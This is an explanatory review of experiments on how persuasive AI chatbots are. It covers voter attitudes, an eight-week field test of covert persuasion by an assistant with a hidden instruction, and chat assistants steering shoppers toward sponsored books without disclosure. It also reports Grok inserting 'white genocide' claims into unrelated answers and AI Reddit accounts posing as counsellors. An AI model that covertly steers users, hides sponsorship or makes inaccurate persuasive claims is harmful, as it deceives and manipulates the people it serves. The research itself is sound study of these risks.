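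Some people also changed whom they planned to vote for. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, people whose chatbot supported Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than those whose chatbot supported Karol Nawrocki, while people whose chatbot supported Nawrocki were 6.3 points more likely to choose Nawrocki than those in the other group. The Polish figures look larger partly because they combine the effects of two opposing chatbots.

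Lin and colleagues told some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots not to use facts or evidence. Poilievre's gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5 under this ban. For Carney and both Polish candidates, the ban made no statistically significant difference to vote choice. However, people can move several points towards a candidate without switching their vote, so the ban could easily have made the chatbots less persuasive without changing many votes.

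In the paper's peer review file (Rand 2025, *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues*), one referee objected that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than voters in general. The referee also noted that about a third of the American effect remained more than a month later, and that the pro-Trump chatbots made more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris ones.

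### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive, in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's scale (the computing power used to train it), its post-training (later training that shapes how it responds), its instructions and what it knew about the user. The table gives each result in points on a scale from 0 to 100, with starting figures from the paper's accepted version.

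| Change | Effect without the change | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 conversation instead of a 200-word message | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
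| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

These gains can't simply be added together, because several may work in the same way. In the first row, a gain of 2.9 points on 6.1 is about 48%, more than the reported 41%.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's attitude. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations did not make them detectably more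 persuasive.

Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more checkable factual claims. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of attitude change. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

Telling a model to use information does not always make it more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, the instruction made little difference on average and weakened GPT-4.1, whose effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. These figures are for people who came to support the chatbot's side, not for movement along an attitude scale. In the second experiment, GPT-5 was also less persuasive with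 the instruction.

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a campaign video. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college tuition, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. The video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical conversation included over 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the difference may be because the chatbots gave people more argument.

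More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. In the British experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Such chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made about six, 16% of them inaccurate.

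False claims do not seem to explain why these chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the three-country studies, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead "by omission".

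### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal before and after a typed conversation with a persuader. The researchers did not say whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group had a non-political chat with GPT-4o.

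The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade with information. They moved attitudes about 13 points more than the control chat did. The table compares them with the human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
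| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

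Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

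The AI lost its lead only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Normally, its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI wrote about 55 words and waited 92 seconds, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That interval rules out anything close to its usual lead.

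The contest suited the AI in other ways. Canvassers usually talk to people instead of typing. The researchers also blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, which stopped people from pasting prepared answers. The persuaders were all strangers, so the results may not apply to friends or doctors.

In the fourth experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. People may respond differently when more of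 their own money is at stake.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A larger share of the effect remains over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month.

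### Information, dialogue or personal details?

A chatbot might persuade people because it supplies a lot of information, responds to them, or knows something about them. The evidence is strongest for the first explanation.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's speed and length, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were almost unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

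This does not fully isolate the effect of information, because slower, shorter messages also gave people more time to think of objections, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested possible causes more directly in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of a conversation at a time. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. A chatbot then argued against the theory. The table shows how many points average belief fell on a 0-to-100 scale in the first of two experiments.

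| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only banning facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The other versions may still differ from the standard one, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard version's effect.

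The short replies had about half as many words and a third fewer claims, yet they worked at least as well, so more information is not always more persuasive. But even the short version made about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed-down AI in the contest with debaters, where extra claims also seemed to matter less as their number grew. Costello and colleagues emphasise how relevant the evidence was to each person's reasons for believing the theory. That relevance may matter more than the number of claims once a chatbot has made a reasonable case.

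The version told only to inform still supplied counterarguments, and belief fell by about as much as it did with the version told to persuade. When all the content supports one side, an instruction to persuade may add little. The same abilities can also spread falsehoods, as in research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

In the British experiments, conversation was about three points more persuasive than a single message, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage. The study used GPT-4 to try to change the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or school education. Some people read a general message, others read one tailored to their background, and others had a six-turn conversation. These approaches generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.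 The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would probably have detected a three-point gain from conversation.

The findings probably differ because Argyle and colleagues' conversations and messages made much the same core arguments, while the British conversations had room for more material than the 200-word messages. Argyle and colleagues also told some chatbots to draw out people's own reasons for changing their minds without offering new arguments. This approach was often the least effective, and on immigration it had no significant effect, which also suggests that the arguments matter more than the dialogue.

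In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs by 14.6 points and a single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced them by 11.8, compared with 1.4 for an unrelated chat. They estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on dialogue, though dialogue may help somewhat.

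Personal details seem to add even less. They increased persuasion by only 0.4 points in the British experiments, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring a message to someone's background. The main contrary evidence is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of online debates. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the debates that did not end in a tie. That figure compares an AI with people, so it does not by itself show how much the personal information helped.

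A chatbot can answer a doubt someone has just expressed without knowing that person's age or party. Relevant replies may therefore be more persuasive than generic ones, even though using personal data produces only small gains.

### What the results imply about links

The book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues compared a persuasive chatbot directly with a search page, but it measured product choice, which raises separate questions about sales tactics. For politics, the nearest comparison is between separate studies. In India's 2014 election, biased link lists raised support for the favoured candidate by 3.6 percentage points. The chatbots tested by Lin and colleagues raised it by 1.4 to 2.1 points in the United States and 5.0 to 7.2 in Canada. These figures all compare people's choices before and after one session, but the voters and candidates were too different to establish which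 method is stronger, and the figures don't clearly show that a persuasive chatbot beats a heavily biased list in a real election.

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, but it may not have the same advantage over links. Typing speed limited how much the debaters could say, whereas a web page can present dozens of claims at once. A person who opens three or four pages arguing for one side may read as much evidence as a chatbot would supply. The experiments with 200-word messages also show that prepared text can shift attitudes by six or seven points without any conversation.

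A link list cannot make sure that anyone reads the pages it links to. People may open nothing, or open a page that argues the other side, while a persuasive chatbot makes its case in every reply. It can also answer an objection immediately, whereas a search user has to find a page that addresses it. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory would have to look for evidence against their own view, which selective exposure makes less likely. Costello and colleagues' single message worked well without a conversation, but the AI had written it to answer the recipient's own reasons for their belief. A list of general articles might be less persuasive, even if the articles contained the same facts.

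## Does political persuasion by chatbot work in everyday use?

A chatbot that covertly argued a political point to its regular users for eight weeks barely changed their opinions. A single openly persuasive conversation changed them about ten times as much. Both results come from a field experiment in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

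The survey experiments that found large effects paid people to discuss one political issue with a chatbot told to persuade them. Most everyday conversations with a chatbot aren't about politics, so a company that wanted to influence its users would have to bring politics into them. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did something cruder in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments.

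Everyday use could also make a chatbot more persuasive than in a survey, because people know the assistant and it can repeat its message for weeks. The field experiment tested both possibilities together.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search and voice chat, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. They used the assistant for four weeks, partly for paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

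The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 had the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

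Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The assistant's hidden instruction was to mention UBI only where it fit naturally, in one or two sentences, and at most once per conversation. People in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The table shows how far each approach moved people towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95% intervals in brackets. For the last row, the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a yes/no vote and counted neutral answers as "no".

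| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitude to UBI (five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes/no vote (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of the hidden arguments is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant because the researchers preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

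### How many people met the argument

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to have at least one conversation in which the assistant mentioned UBI, but after five weeks only about a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home screen, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had such a conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

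The exposure bottleneck is that an argument can persuade only the people it reaches. The assistant mentioned universal basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, although the researchers had picked the topic because there were many chances to bring it up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work matters in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

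The figure of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the hidden instruction with everyone who was not, whether or not their assistant ever mentioned UBI. Comparing only the people who met the argument with everyone else would be misleading, because they had talked more about money and work and might have differed in other ways. An intent-to-treat effect is a good measure of what a company could achieve across all its users, but it understates the effect on those who received the message. If the 40% who never encountered UBI were unaffected, then:

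0.034 = 0.60 × effect on those exposed + 0.40 × 0

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of exposure that counts only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on them was 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

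On either definition, the open conversation was still five or six times as persuasive. Low exposure therefore explains about a factor of two of the tenfold gap, and the rest must come from what happened when people did encounter the argument.

### Why the argument did so little when it arrived

The hidden arguments were short. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, one mention would produce a shift of:

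0.36 × 54 ÷ 212 ≈ 0.09 SD

That is close to the 0.068 SD estimated for people who received the argument. But those people received it in about 2.7 conversations on average, so brevity explains the result only if repeated mentions added little or the effects of earlier ones had mostly worn off.

The effects in the stealth group may well have worn off. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read about UBI weeks before the final survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey experiment in which a chatbot's effect on immigration attitudes fell from 0.363 points on a five-point scale to 0.206 after five weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be about 0.2 SD, well above the effect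 in the stealth group. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure the fading directly with a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

The effect may have faded over time. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey. Among them, the effect on those who received the argument was about 0.14 SD, compared with 0.087 SD among those who had such a conversation within a week. The respondents in the one-day group were not a random subset, so the pattern is only suggestive.

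Velez and colleagues also argue that more exposure did not produce more persuasion. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, yet the effect was no larger. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the effect across the whole stealth group works out at about 0.03 SD per persuasive conversation, so one extra conversation would have added too little for the experiment to detect.

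The assistant's gentle delivery probably mattered too. When arguing against UBI, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts, and it raised the subject less often than when arguing in favour. The hidden arguments moved supporters of UBI by 0.022 SD and opponents by 0.057. But supporters moved further than opponents in the open conversation (0.42 compared with 0.22), so they were not simply harder to persuade.

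A side experiment on the same platform shows that a hidden instruction to the assistant can shift people's attitudes when they are already discussing the subject. During the four weeks before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health. For the rest, it gave both sides. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.101 SD after three weeks, and after nine weeks it was about 0.03 SD and no longer detectable.

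This instruction was also less restrained, because it did not limit the assistant to one brief mention and told it to word its web searches to find evidence of benefits. The choice of content may therefore have contributed as much as the arguments. The researchers did not preregister this test, and the topic differs from UBI, so the two effects are only roughly comparable.

### The cost of being noticed

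A company could overcome these obstacles by having its assistant raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, the stealth group rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias, both on five-point scales. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

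Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion could drive customers away, but the evidence so far is weak. The differences barely reached statistical significance, and the study did not detect lower trust in the assistant or fewer messages in the stealth group. People found the open conversation far more biased, but it still persuaded them.

A reputation for bias may reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness more than a vague impression of bias does. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had first warned people that it was biased against their side.

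### Getting voters to reply

Political campaigns can openly invite voters to talk to a chatbot, but voters have to accept. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that getting someone's attention is harder.

Before the 2026 midterm elections, a growing number of American campaigns used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Response rates were low. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied. In a Wisconsin court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor told Wisconsin Public Radio that its virtual assistant had texted more than 1.1 million voters and received responses from over 10,000, or about 0.9%. A partner at a firm that sells such services put the rate higher, at 5–10%, in WNYC's *Some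 are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

If the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had shifted by about two percentage points, as likely voters did after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot in 2024, the group would have gained roughly 200 votes from 1.1 million people. A less familiar race might produce a larger shift per conversation, but the low response rate would still keep the total small.

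Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages. They still estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

That comparison depends heavily on one assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would have only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The median expert said 14% for advertisements. With that figure, and their price of 5 cents per viewing and lasting survey effect of 5 percentage points, the cost per persuaded voter becomes:

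$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

So advertisements could easily be cheaper than chatbots, even though a chatbot is at least as persuasive once someone is talking to it.

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations with chatbots. Polling errors also have many causes, so a shift of a point or less could go unnoticed.

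### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. Their evidence supports this for the case of a company that wants to slip an unrelated political message into ordinary conversations. The experiment even made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because opinions on the chosen issue move easily, the payments kept people talking, and the researchers changed the platform to create more openings.

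Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train the model to be persuasive. Most people used the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, which had shifted views on UBI by 0.56 SD in a preliminary test of open persuasion, compared with 0.82 SD for the optional Claude Sonnet 5. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The study lasted eight weeks, whereas someone might use the same assistant for years, and many participants first encountered UBI only in the last three weeks. The experiment also did not test slanting answers across many subjects or favouring certain sources, both of which a company could do.

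The most important exception is people who raise politics themselves, because the bottleneck does not apply to them. In a covert experiment on Reddit, for example, researchers from Zurich had AI accounts reply in a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. Some accounts used false identities, such as a trauma counsellor, so the ranking does not measure the strength of their arguments alone.

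Velez and colleagues reply that political questions are rare. They cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On their own platform, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms. But a small share of conversations can involve many people. The platform's 1,501 midterm conversations over eight weeks amount to almost one for every two participants, although some people probably had several and most had none. In the May survey by Change Research that caucusai reported, 68% of registered voters expected to use news articles to learn about candidates, and 15% expected to use a chatbot.

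They also point out that people who ask about politics tend to be the most engaged, and that engaged people are the hardest to persuade. This is probably true of a presidential race, but it is less reassuring for an obscure judge or ballot measure, where even an engaged voter may know little. Biased link lists had their largest effects when the choices were unfamiliar.

Search engines face a similar limit, because a biased ranking reaches only people who search for the topic. A chatbot can bring up a subject its user never mentioned more easily than a list of links can, but doing so persuaded people very little in this experiment. The greater risk is a slanted answer to a question the user chose to ask, and the survey experiments are a better guide to that situation than the 0.034 SD effect measured in the field.

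## Do chat assistants steer purchases more than search does?

Steering means moving a user's choice towards an option that the operator or a sponsor prefers. It should be easier in shopping than in politics, because someone who asks what to buy is inviting a recommendation, while a chatbot with a hidden political message has to wait for a chance to bring it up. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chat assistant steered people far more than a search page did, but only when the researchers told it to sell. Data from real shops suggest that assistants can raise sales and send people to particular products, but those data include no comparison with a search page.

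### Five ways to promote a book

The 2,012 participants were Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each picked a title from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books costing between $2.99 and $10, and expected to receive it. The search page showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. The chat assistant asked what people wanted and showed five books at a time in a swipeable row, one of them sponsored. Both tools searched the same catalogue by similarity of meaning, so the experiment isolates the effect of format better than most experiments on chat and search.

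The software picked the sponsored titles at random from the books that matched each request. On average, they suited people no better or worse than the others.

| Tool | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% |
| Chat | Put them first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% |
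| Chat | Persuaded people to choose them | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% |
| Chat | Persuaded people, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% |
| Chat | Persuaded people subtly, to avoid suspicion | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% |

The 4.4-point difference between search and neutral chat, which measures the effect of format alone, was not statistically significant. Chat placement beat the 20% expected from random choices, while search placement did not reliably beat it. But these comparisons with chance do not show that a top position has more influence in chat than in search, because they do not compare the two tools with each other.

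Telling the chat assistant to persuade added another 34.4 points. If the sales talk put nobody off a sponsored book, it won over nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else:

34.4 ÷ (100 − 26.8) ≈ 47%

The persuasive assistant was instructed to persuade, but it also wrote its own descriptions of all five books, whereas people read the catalogue's descriptions with neutral placement. Salvi and colleagues did not test an assistant that wrote its own descriptions without trying to sell. But impartial descriptions seem unlikely to favour a randomly chosen title by anything like 34 points, so the instruction to persuade probably explains nearly all of the increase.

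The 38.8-point gap between the persuasive assistant and search shows that a chatbot with a sales pitch beats a list without one. The search page moved sponsored books up but did nothing else to sell them. A shop could also give sponsored books glowing descriptions on an ordinary results page and make the rest sound dull. This comparison does not measure how much of the pitch would work equally well there.

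Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned each chat user one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235B, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek v3.2. When the models were simply told to persuade, the share of users choosing a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. They found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons, and concluded that current models share the ability to persuade. All five clearly have this ability, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so some models could be considerably better at selling than others.

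### How the assistants sold

To find out which sales tactics the assistants used, the researchers defined 11 tactics, six that promote a book and five that make one less appealing. They had three other AI models check every description in the 1,207 persuasive conversations, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed it was there.

The table lists the six most relevant tactics. The middle column shows how much more often the plainly persuasive assistant used each one in favour of sponsored books. The last column gives an estimate of how much more likely people were to choose a sponsored book if the assistant used the tactic as one-sidedly as possible instead of treating all the books alike.

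| Tactic | Gap in use (points) | Associated rise in sponsored choices (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise for sponsored books | 96 | −8.0 (−22.4 to 6.5) |
| Linking sponsored books to the person's tastes | 65 | 11.8 (3.8 to 19.8) |
| Praise that the catalogue could not confirm | 43 | 4.3 (−3.6 to 12.1) |
| Citing sponsored books' popularity | 33 | −2.6 (−10.9 to 5.7) |
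| Caveats and warnings about the other books | 55 | 20.9 (10.9 to 31.0) |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of the other books | 42 | 18.9 (7.7 to 30.0) |

The assistant also wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of only three points.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants persuaded people more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. The figures fit that conclusion but do not establish it. Almost every sponsored book received lavish praise, so there were too few conversations without it to measure its effect. The interval for linking a book to someone's tastes also overlaps with those for caveats and flat descriptions, so the ranking of these three tactics is uncertain.

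A more basic problem is that the models chose their own tactics. If only the sponsored book suited a request, an honest assistant would also have expressed doubts about the other four, and the person would probably have picked the sponsored one anyway. The tactics in the table predict people's choices, but only an experiment that assigned the tactics at random could show how much each one changed those choices.

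Both the plainly persuasive assistant and the subtle version were told never to mention sponsorship, but the subtle version was also told to avoid suspicion and keep its descriptions similar in length. It neglected the other books less obviously, with the gap in flat descriptions falling from 42 points to 8 and the gap in caveats from 55 to 38. It also linked sponsored books to people's tastes less often. The subtle version was 20.5 points less persuasive, and changes in tactics statistically account for 11.8 of those points. Even so, people chose sponsored books 13.8 points more often with it than with the neutral assistant.

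### Whether people noticed, and whether they minded

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had were asked which books the tool favoured. Participants also decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead, and decided again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

| Tool and promotion | Noticed bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Kept the book | Change after learning the truth (points) |
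|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Accuracy means the average share of the books people named that were sponsored. Search users who reported bias did little better than the 20% expected from guessing, so some were probably just suspicious. People who noticed bias in a persuasive assistant usually picked out the right books, but most people noticed nothing. Salvi and colleagues combine the two measures by scoring everyone who noticed nothing as zero. Detection was then 17.9% with plain persuasion and 9.5% with subtle persuasion.

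The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The warning and labels may have helped somewhat, but even a 15-point reduction would have left more than half of the persuasion effect in place.

Only 39.9% of the people who saw the labels reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed that a book was sponsored but did not connect this to the assistant's advice. Some may also have felt that openly labelled promotion was not "bias", much as most people in Epstein's experiment did not mention bias even when labels had alerted them to it. The labelled and subtle versions ran in February 2026 and the other three in January, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two batches. This probably made little difference, because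 both batches used the same recruitment method and ran only a few weeks apart.

People seemed to enjoy shopping as much with the persuasive assistant as with the neutral one. They rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both, compared with 3.85 for search. A shop therefore could not have told from customer satisfaction scores that its assistant was steering people.

The persuaded participants were also no more willing to give up their book for a dollar, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. The offer is a weak test of whether people got the book they wanted. In every condition, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. Few people seem to have valued their choice highly, and because all the books came from lists of readers' favourites, swapping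 one suitable title for another may have mattered little to them. Steering someone towards an unsuitable laptop or loan could do more harm.

Learning about the sponsorship changed some minds. With the plainly persuasive assistant, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar instead, while 5 switched the other way. With search, 10 of 133 gave up their book and 5 switched the other way. The drop in the number keeping their book was as large among people who had seen the labels, even though they already knew that some books were sponsored. Hearing that the assistant had been trying to influence them may have bothered them more than the sponsorship itself.

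### An earlier experiment with two products

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) tested a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. The assistant asked people about their preferences and subtly promoted one of two products, without lying. The researchers varied which product it promoted, and people then made a hypothetical purchase.

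Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had promoted the other one. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 34.4 points in the book experiment, because it compares a push towards one product with a push towards its rival, whereas the book experiment compares a push with neutral advice. If the pushes in each direction were equally strong, each would have moved about 18% of people away from what they would have chosen with a neutral assistant. The study didn't include a neutral assistant, so this can't be checked, and it didn't include a search page either.

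About 61% of people noticed the steering, far more than in the book experiment. Having only two products may have made it easier to tell which one the assistant was promoting. The assistant still influenced people who noticed, but less strongly than those who didn't.

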